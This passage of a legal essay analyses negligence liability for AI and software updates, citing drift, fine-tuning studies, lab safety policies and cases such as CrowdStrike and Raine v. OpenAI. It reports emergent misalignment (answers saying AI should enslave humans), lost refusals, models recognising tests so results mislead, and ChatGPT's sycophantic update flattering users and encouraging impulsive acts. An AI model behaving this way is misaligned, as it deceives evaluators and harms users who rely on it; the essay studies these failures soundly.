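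This test compared the developer's figures with one hospital's results. It shows that performance may not carry over to a new place, but it didn't track the model over time, so it doesn't show a decline. The same hospital also saw drift, however. It switched the model off in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The maker of a medical model released in 2026 can hardly claim that the risk of drift was unknown.

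### Language models after further training

Drift does not change the model itself. For models that developers train again, the most relevant evidence comes from experiments on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When they asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when they repeated the training with the same insecure code in examples where users asked for it for a security class, so the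 code alone did not cause it. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would have missed the change.

Other researchers have produced the effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote. One method raised its honesty score to 79.4 per cent, well above the original, but 24.2 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. A company that checked the repair only with the honesty test would have concluded that the repaired model was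 better than the original.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the damage from narrow fine-tuning a developer could predict. The damage is broad but uneven, and a fine-tuned model answers some questions badly and others well. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of models reading the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and found that it predicted how well aligned the later answers to particular questions would be. They also varied the schedule of learning in one fine-tuning task, but found no strong case in which the model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. If such predictions become reliable, developers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the damage. For now this is a research method, and a court would be unlikely to expect every developer to use it.

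Experiments like these are good evidence of cause because the researchers compare a model before and after a single change. They are weaker evidence about commercial updates because the researchers deliberately used harmful training data, and a company would normally add safety training and test the model again before releasing it. But in 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples could also weaken a chatbot's refusals, though less severely.

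The best recent evidence from a commercial update concerns OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing by outside specialists in biological risks, who received early access on 26 October. One test used requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant of the new model rarely refused, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. The variants with all safeguards switched on had refused throughout.

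This fault reached no customers, but it shows that a leading company can unintentionally lose a safety behaviour between two versions, and that a specific test can find the loss in days. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, also disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits) had fallen during development. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response. A company that has published such findings will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a loss of safety in its next update. A 2025 OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users had already shown that such a change can reach the public.

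A comparison of two versions cannot show what happens over a long series of updates. Small losses might accumulate or cancel out, and a company that releases a version every five hours has far more opportunities for either than one that releases every two months. The evidence about continuous learning is even more indirect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's example of a coding assistant that becomes increasingly compliant is a thought experiment, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

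### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it will with customers, and that assumption has become less safe. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested and what for. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, released only in September. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comments that the older model already recognised tests to a high degree, sometimes without showing this in its written reasoning.

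Researchers can count the cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but this gives only a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere. To establish that, researchers have to compare how it behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't. As models improve, it becomes harder to test them without their realising it.

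A developer might argue in its defence that it tested thoroughly and the model hid the problem. The argument has some force if the developer had no reason to suspect that the model would do this. A company that has reported that its own model can recognise tests knows that a good result may be misleading. OpenAI acknowledged in a note added in September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In the insulin app, test recognition could affect the language model that reads the patient's description of her meal. It hardly affects the part that estimates doses, which is a narrow calculation that cannot recognise a test.

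### Foreseeable kinds of failure and unpredictable cases

By late 2026, the evidence makes deterioration after release a foreseeable class of risk for developers of medical AI and large language models. The main evidence is the sepsis model for drift, the fine-tuning experiments for retraining, and companies' own reports about new versions. The recall studies are weaker evidence because they hardly measure change. The case is less direct for continuous learning, because few such products exist to study. But a developer that lets a system alter its own weights in use knows from the fine-tuning experiments that a narrow change in training can have broad effects, and it has given up the chance to test each result.

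The date of release still matters. A company sued over a model it released in 2023 could fairly answer that emergent misalignment was unknown at the time, though it couldn't say that about drift. A company that releases an update in December 2026 can't give that answer about either. In negligence, the relevant knowledge is what the developer should have had when it sent the update, even if the first version is years older. (EU product liability law deals with undiscoverable defects through a separate defence.)

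Developers still can't predict well which behaviour will fail, for whom, how often or after which update. The maker of the insulin app can foresee that a monthly version may harm a small group of patients, but without testing each group it can't tell whether that will be young children, pregnant women or people who exercise at night. It can't get a probability from the published studies either, because none of them measures failures per dose or per conversation. A court can expect the maker to look for such groups, but not to have known beforehand which patients would be harmed.

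Plaintiffs will have the most difficulty when the type of harm is unusual. Suppose the supplier of the app's language model fine-tunes it for an unrelated purpose, and the model starts urging a patient to stop eating instead of counting carbohydrates. Starvation is a different kind of injury from the harm a miscalculated dose causes, and a few years ago most judges would probably have considered it unforeseeable. The patient's lawyer could now cite Betley and colleagues to show that narrow training can have such effects. The app's maker would answer that an experiment with deliberately insecure code did not put a carbohydrate-counting company on notice of this risk, and a jury might well agree.

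## What reasonable care requires before release

Negligence law requires a developer to take reasonable care, not to prevent every foreseeable harm regardless of expense. When an update injures someone, the jury must therefore decide whether the developer should have tested more than it did. The best-known approach to that decision comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a dispute over a sunken barge.

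### The Learned Hand formula

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had readjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

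Hand wrote that no general rule could settle when an owner is liable for leaving a barge unattended, because the danger changes with the place and the time. He made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B < PL, meaning that the burden of the precaution is less than the expected harm it would prevent. A storm or a crowded harbour raises P. But Hand also accepted that a bargee must go ashore at times, so keeping him aboard is a burden too. He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

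Hand put no figures into the formula. Economists and lawyers, above all the judge Richard Posner, later built a general theory of negligence on it. They also refined it to compare the cost of a precaution with the *reduction* in expected harm, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. This matters for testing, because every test misses some faults.

### One update or twenty

The insulin app shows how the formula works and where it becomes ambiguous. All the figures in this example are invented.

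Suppose a bad update adds 2 harmful doses per 100,000 uses, and patients use the app 2 million times before the next update replaces it. The bad update then causes 40 harms, which cost $2 million at an average of $50,000 each. Suppose also that one update in ten is bad, that the maker can't tell which without a trial, and that a trial catches 70 per cent of the bad ones. A trial then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × $2 million, or $140,000.

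If the maker has to set up a separate trial for $300,000, the trial costs more than it saves, and under the formula the maker may skip it. The same is true of each later update, so a maker that considers each update alone never runs a trial. Over 20 updates, it can expect to release two bad ones and cause 80 harms, even though none of its decisions was careless under the formula.

Now suppose the maker builds a shared test system, with stored glucose records, simulated patients and staff to run it. The system costs $300,000 a year plus $20,000 per run. The maker sends 20 updates that year (twelve monthly versions and eight smaller fixes). For simplicity, suppose all 20 carry the same risk.

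| Invented figures | Separate trial for one update | Shared system for 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $300,000 | $300,000 + (20 × $20,000) = $700,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | $140,000 | 20 × $140,000 = $2.8 million |
| Does the formula require it? | No | Yes |

The app, the patients and the danger are the same in both columns, but the answer depends on whether the court examines one update or the whole process for releasing updates.

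The plaintiff has much influence over that choice. The legal scholar Mark Grady pointed out in the 1980s that the plaintiff in a negligence case names the precaution the defendant should have taken, and the court then weighs it. A patient's lawyer would name the shared system. The maker could reply that only one update injured the patient, but the reply is weak, because a company that releases 20 updates a year has no reason to build a new trial for each. By the third update, the shared system has saved more than it cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks from its models, takes the same approach to costs. It calls for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and notes that the company can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next.

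The patient still has to prove causation, which depends on the single update that hurt her. If the system catches 70 per cent of bad updates, it would more likely than not have caught that one. If it caught only 40 per cent, it would still be worth building, because it would save $1.6 million for $700,000, but the maker could argue that it would probably have missed this fault. Courts that relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear, as in *Zuchowicz*, might not accept that argument.

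Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If monitoring after release would stop any bad update after a quarter of its uses, the shared system prevents only $700,000 of harm, exactly what it costs. If the app has a tenth of the users, the system prevents $280,000 of harm and the formula doesn't require it, although each patient runs the same risk per dose. That shouldn't excuse a small maker, because it can take the cheaper precaution of releasing fewer updates. Patients would then wait longer for improvements.

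Real figures for the burden of precaution (B) are scarce. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring at OpenAI has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. That is a large burden, but a competitor with similar models would find it harder to call such a precaution impractical once OpenAI had accepted it.

### Objections to the formula

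Many people object to putting a price on injury at all. In the example, the $50,000 per harm is an average that could include a death. US transport regulators have valued the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. If one of the 40 harms is a death valued at $10 million and the others still average $50,000, a bad update costs $11.95 million, and even the separate trial saves far more than its $300,000 cost. This result depends on the value assigned to a death, which no engineer can measure.

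There is also a moral objection that better figures would not resolve. The maker keeps the money it saves by not testing, while patients who never agreed to the trade-off suffer the overdoses. Scholars such as Ernest Weinrib, who understand tort law as a matter of justice between two people, deny that a gain to one can excuse a wrong to the other. Defenders of the formula answer that any maker that stops testing has implicitly decided how much the remaining risk matters. They are right, and too much delay can also hurt patients who are using a worse version, but it doesn't follow that the maker should be the one to decide.

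Juries may punish a company for weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about fires in the Ford Pinto, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the award to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld that amount, condemning Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". A developer that records its reasons for skipping a test therefore takes a risk that a developer with no records avoids, which gives developers a bad incentive not to keep records. The cost-benefit formula is less common in courtrooms than in textbooks. Richard Wright, a critic of the economic theory of negligence, has argued that courts rarely decide cases by the formula, and California's standard jury instruction leaves it out.

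Some older cases set a stricter rule for very dangerous work. In *Hysell v. Swift & Co* (1899), the Missouri Court of Appeals repeated a US Supreme Court principle that people in such occupations must use "all appliances readily attainable known to science" to prevent accidents. Because the rule covers only "readily attainable" appliances, the burden of a precaution still counts, but much less than it does under B < PL. Under this rule, a maker of dose-advising software could hardly leave out a test its engineers could run in an afternoon.

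The formula works worst for rare catastrophes. Suppose an update might help someone cause $100 billion of damage (another invented figure). If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected harm is $10,000 and a $300,000 precaution looks wasteful. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $1 million and the same precaution is clearly required. Nobody has data that could show which probability is right, because the event has never happened.

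The leading developers have not solved this problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the company publishes capability tiers and no probabilities. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out one of its danger thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, required judgments "more subjective than we would like". A California State Assembly analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report on the resulting dilemma: early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave no time to act.

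Liability is also less effective at this scale, because no company can pay for a harm larger than its assets. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare AI with nuclear power, where a 1957 US statute caps the industry's liability. They note that the cap limits what victims can recover but not the damage itself. For such risks, the formula is most useful for precautions cheap enough to pass under any plausible estimate. A developer can't use it to decide how much to spend beyond that.

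### Custom and the expert's knowledge

When P and L are unknown, a court can look at what other companies do. The leading case on how much weight to give that practice is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), also by Hand. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With working receivers, their masters would have heard the storm warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper* reports that four other tugs in the area had radios, heard the warnings and anchored safely.

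No law required the radios, and the evidence about custom was mixed. Witnesses had described their use as almost universal, while Hand found that only one line of tugs supplied them. He held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He reasoned that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A developer therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors also skip a test. The case also supports looking at the whole update process, because a radio that might have been a poor purchase for one calm voyage could still be worth buying for years of use.

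Courts have traditionally given more weight to custom in medicine, where a doctor who follows accepted practice is usually safe from liability. *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a famous exception. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had it. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight before her doctors tested her at 32. The Washington Supreme Court held them negligent even though they had followed professional custom, because the pressure test was cheap, simple and harmless. Few courts have followed *Helling*, but it shows that even a very rare harm can justify a test, at least when the rate of harm is known, as it was for glaucoma but is not for most AI failures.

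Expertise also raises the standard, because people with special knowledge have to use it, and a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court added that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its product. The maker of the insulin app therefore has to know what diabetes specialists know about illness and insulin, even if it is only a software company. If it builds on a supplier's language model, it must also know enough about such models to test the part that counts carbohydrates, or hire someone who does.

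American courts have mostly refused to give programmers a professional standard of their own, like the one for doctors. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a tort of "computer malpractice". Developers remain subject to the ordinary standard of reasonable care, under which industry custom is evidence but does not settle whether a developer was careful enough.

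### When laboratories test a changed model again

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed rules on when a model needs new safety work. Neither company promises to repeat every test for every update.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that earlier safeguards don't address. Covered releases include all new frontier models, major changes in how people can use an existing model (such as letting customers fine-tune it), and small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think its capability has risen significantly.

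This rule is partly circular, since OpenAI can't discover an unexpected increase without measuring something. The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap. Under it, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it will reassess the risks and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It may decide not to update a report for reasons such as a plan to release a more capable model within a month.

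The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a schedule for publishing risk analyses but has no general requirement to retest after each update. Anthropic publishes a report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used internally, it has 30 days to publish one after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

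Anthropic used to run the tests at a fixed interval, initially three months. According to Anthropic, it once finished three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. An advantage of a fixed interval is that a system changed often by small updates eventually gets tested, even if no single update is significant.

Most of these triggers depend on a model becoming more capable. But the fault SecureBio found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was a lost refusal, and narrow fine-tuning can make a model misaligned without making it more capable. OpenAI did test that model before release, so its practice was better than the minimum in its written rules. The policies also concern catastrophes. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the harm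 of one patient's overdose.

### Safety policies as evidence of custom

A plaintiff could still offer these documents as evidence of what careful developers do. There are signs of a common practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's policy when setting criteria for which risks to track. California has made some of the practice compulsory. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the state's SB 53 requires a company to publish a report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. JD Supra's *California SB 53* adds that a large developer must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial.

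Custom, however, means what companies regularly do, and a policy only states what one company intends. The policies also change quickly: Anthropic's has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Since February 2026, the company has said that it can't commit alone to everything it recommends for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new reports let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. If courts treated such policies as the measure of care, companies could lower the standard by rewriting them together, and *The T. J. Hooper* is the best protection against that.

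The safety reports that both companies publish with new models may be better evidence of custom, because they record completed tests. A company's own policy is likely to matter most in a suit against that company. Many American courts let jurors hear that a defendant broke its internal rules, though the breach doesn't prove negligence by itself. New York excludes such rules where they demand more than reasonable care, to avoid punishing companies for setting high standards. Plaintiffs can use a company's public statements in a similar way. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before frontier training runs of a certain kind continue. It called full safety cases an aspiration, but a plaintiff would quote the first remark if OpenAI had continued such a run without the documentation.

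Scholars disagree about whether all this can define a "reasonable AI developer" against whom jurors could judge a defendant. Kierans and colleagues think it can. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal force through negligence law, and that good records protect responsible developers. Their main authority, the tugboat case, shows that an industry can't excuse itself by its customs, but it doesn't show that a voluntary standard binds anyone. Their own account of Fukushima also gives reason for caution about records, since Japan's nuclear industry kept up formal compliance before the 2011 disaster while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

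Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts examine the AI system itself. They worry that a system's autonomy hides the human choices behind it and so shields developers. They would treat the system's observable features as evidence about the people responsible, and use its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would help a patient who can't obtain the maker's internal files. But it is an imperfect substitute for those files, because a product can have sensible safeguards that nobody tested after the last update.

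Others, like Gabriel Weil, would rather not rely on negligence. Bryan Choi has argued that courts should judge conventional software developers by professional custom, as they judge doctors. But in 2024 he wrote that AI was not ready for the same treatment and that strict liability suited it better for now. His caution is sensible for frontier models, whose makers still disagree about what a good test is. It is less persuasive for the insulin app, because diabetes specialists know what a dangerous dose looks like and jurors can understand that the maker could have run a $20,000 test and didn't.

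## How courts and regulators have judged harmful software updates

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a company should have tested an update more before releasing it. The best-documented failures involve ordinary software, and most of the evidence comes from settlements, complaints and the companies' own reports. These sources carry different weight. In a settled case, the company never contested the regulator's findings at a hearing. A complaint gives one side's allegations, and a judge who lets them proceed, as in *Garcia*, hasn't found them to be true.

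### Knight Capital and the eighth server

In 2012 Knight Capital, an American brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August a faulty software update caused it to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated and issued *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the main account of the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

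Knight was adding code to its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and did not retest Power Peg.

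From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. That server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

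Knight had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened at 9:30, its system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market.

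The SEC brought the case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading directly on exchanges. It found that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. It also criticised Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend drill when trading began on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first under the rule.

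The SEC didn't have to prove that Knight had injured anyone, so the order isn't a judgment on negligence. But the "reasonably designed" standard is close to reasonable care, and a second technician's check would have cost very little. The order also shows a limit of staged release, in which a developer sends an update to a small share of users first and widens the release only if monitoring shows no problem. Knight installed its code in stages, but the flagged orders began only on 1 August, so the earlier stages could not have revealed the fault.

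### CrowdStrike's update and Delta's lawsuit

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file of new detection rules that crashed computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule that the company had introduced in February. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so Falcon never looked for the missing input. The first few rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had the wildcard. One of the new rules in July required a specific value in that field, which made Falcon read past the end of the input list in memory and crash Windows.

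CrowdStrike had run a stress test and 12 automated test cases on the new type of rule, but it had not run the new rules in Falcon itself. An automatic validator approved the July file because it was built on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply 21 inputs. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company relied on tests from March. CrowdStrike obtained Microsoft certification for each new version of Falcon, but not for each new file of this kind, because it classed these files as configuration data rather than code.

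CrowdStrike also sent the file to customers without a staged release. The file was live for 78 minutes, and more than eight million devices crashed. Withdrawing it did not repair them, and technicians had to fix many by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of those machines, about 80,000 would have crashed. The crashes began almost at once, so a first stage of a few minutes would have revealed them. A security company's need to send new rules quickly to counter attackers is therefore a weak argument against staging in this case. CrowdStrike concluded in its own analysis that it should release every such file in stages. It has since done so and given customers more control over when they receive new files.

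Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that the company had released the update without minimal testing or staged deployment (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, she relied on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and on a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company did something "horribly wrong". She found these sufficient under the "indulgent standards" that apply when a defendant asks a court to dismiss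 a case.

The judge did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, or even careless. CrowdStrike's own analysis makes it plausible that a test on a single computer would have exposed the fault, since the new rules would have crashed any affected version of Falcon that ran them. But gross negligence in Georgia means a lack of even slight care, and CrowdStrike can point to its stress test, its 12 test cases and its validator. A jury could decide that the company was careless but not grossly negligent.

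Reports differ on how much of the case survived. Reuters wrote that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, including the claim of gross negligence. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the judge dismissed claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. Both sides agree that she granted CrowdStrike's motion only in part. Delta's claim of computer trespass, which alleges that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised back door in Delta's systems, also survived. CrowdStrike said in its quarterly report of June 2026 that discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, was still under way.

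### Apple's battery update

Apple's update did what the company intended, unlike the mistaken releases by Knight and CrowdStrike. Old iPhone batteries sometimes could not supply enough power when the processor was working hard, so the phones shut down without warning. In January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, which slowed the processor on some older models when the battery was worn. A month later Apple reported that unexpected shutdowns had fallen by more than 80 per cent on the iPhone 6s and more than 70 per cent on the iPhone 6.

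By that measure the update succeeded. But Apple had not clearly told owners that the update would slow their phones, and some bought new ones when a new battery would have solved the problem. Apple confirmed the slowdown in December 2017, after an outside developer published speed measurements. It then apologised, cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 and later let owners switch the slowdown off.

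Owners sued, alleging that Apple had hidden the effect and interfered with their phones without permission. A federal court in California combined the suits as *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation*, and the judge dismissed some claims and let others continue. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million without admitting wrongdoing. After appeals, owners received about $92 per claim in 2024. Apple also paid $113 million to more than 30 US states in a separate settlement. No American court decided whether the update was careless or the phones were defective.

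Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million in 2018 after finding that it had pressed iPhone owners to install updates without giving them adequate information or an effective way to restore their phones' earlier performance. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France for failing to warn owners that updates could slow their phones. Both authorities applied consumer protection law, so their decisions don't define reasonable care.

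Apple knew what the update did but did not give owners an explanation or a choice, so more testing for faults would not have helped them. An AI developer faces the same problem when a change makes a model more cautious, cheaper to run or better on average, but leaves some users with a worse service and no explanation.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. No court has ruled on the update. OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release.

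OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal (a score used in training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company checked the new version in four ways:

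- It ran automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of chat performance and personality.
- Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it behaved.
- Safety tests examined mainly whether malicious users could obtain dangerous help, and also how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small number of users tried the model in a trial that compared it with the existing version.

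The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk "for a while" and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

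By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

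Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes from OpenAI's statements that the release was premature. That is a fair reading, though OpenAI's mistake was more a failure to test for a risk it knew about than a general lack of testing. A person injured by the model's advice during those few days would have good evidence of breach, since OpenAI had added a signal that rewarded user approval without measuring whether the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI could answer that "slightly off" is a vague warning and that a company can't withhold every update that a few testers dislike. The injured person would also have to prove that the earlier version would have answered differently, which may be difficult because GPT-4o already tended to agree with users.

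### Shortened testing in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' suit concerns the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and later changes to its rules. They can't blame the sycophantic update, which came two weeks after his death. They allege design defects and failure to warn, under strict liability and negligence.

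Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rushed GPT-4o to market and bypassed safety protocols, and that people at the company overrode recommendations to delay the launch. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed some of its tests into a single week, but those tests concerned catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. Even if a jury believed that OpenAI had rushed the tests, the parents suing the company would still have to connect the missing work to conversations about suicide.

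The lawyers allege that OpenAI's rush to launch produced contradictory rules. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced them with rules that told the model to encourage users in distress to seek support, but also told it not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care with it instead, although the rules still forbade encouraging or enabling self-harm.

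The lawyers' other argument is about the tests themselves. They infer from OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. On those tests, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5 per cent. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI also publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

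This is unusually useful evidence of causation because OpenAI later ran the kind of test that had been missing and published the result. But the later test used harder material as well as longer conversations, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since launch, so the version it tested may have behaved differently from the ones Adam used. The parents must also show that a reasonable developer would have run such a test in 2024. That seems likely, since long conversations were an ordinary use of ChatGPT.

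OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, calling the death a tragedy but saying that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. It also says that it tested its models before and after release.

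The 2026 rulings in the California suits against OpenAI have been procedural. In February, the San Francisco court where the Raines filed their suit coordinated twelve of the cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Neither that order nor the federal ruling in *Lyons* considered how much testing OpenAI should have done.

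### Signs of poor diligence

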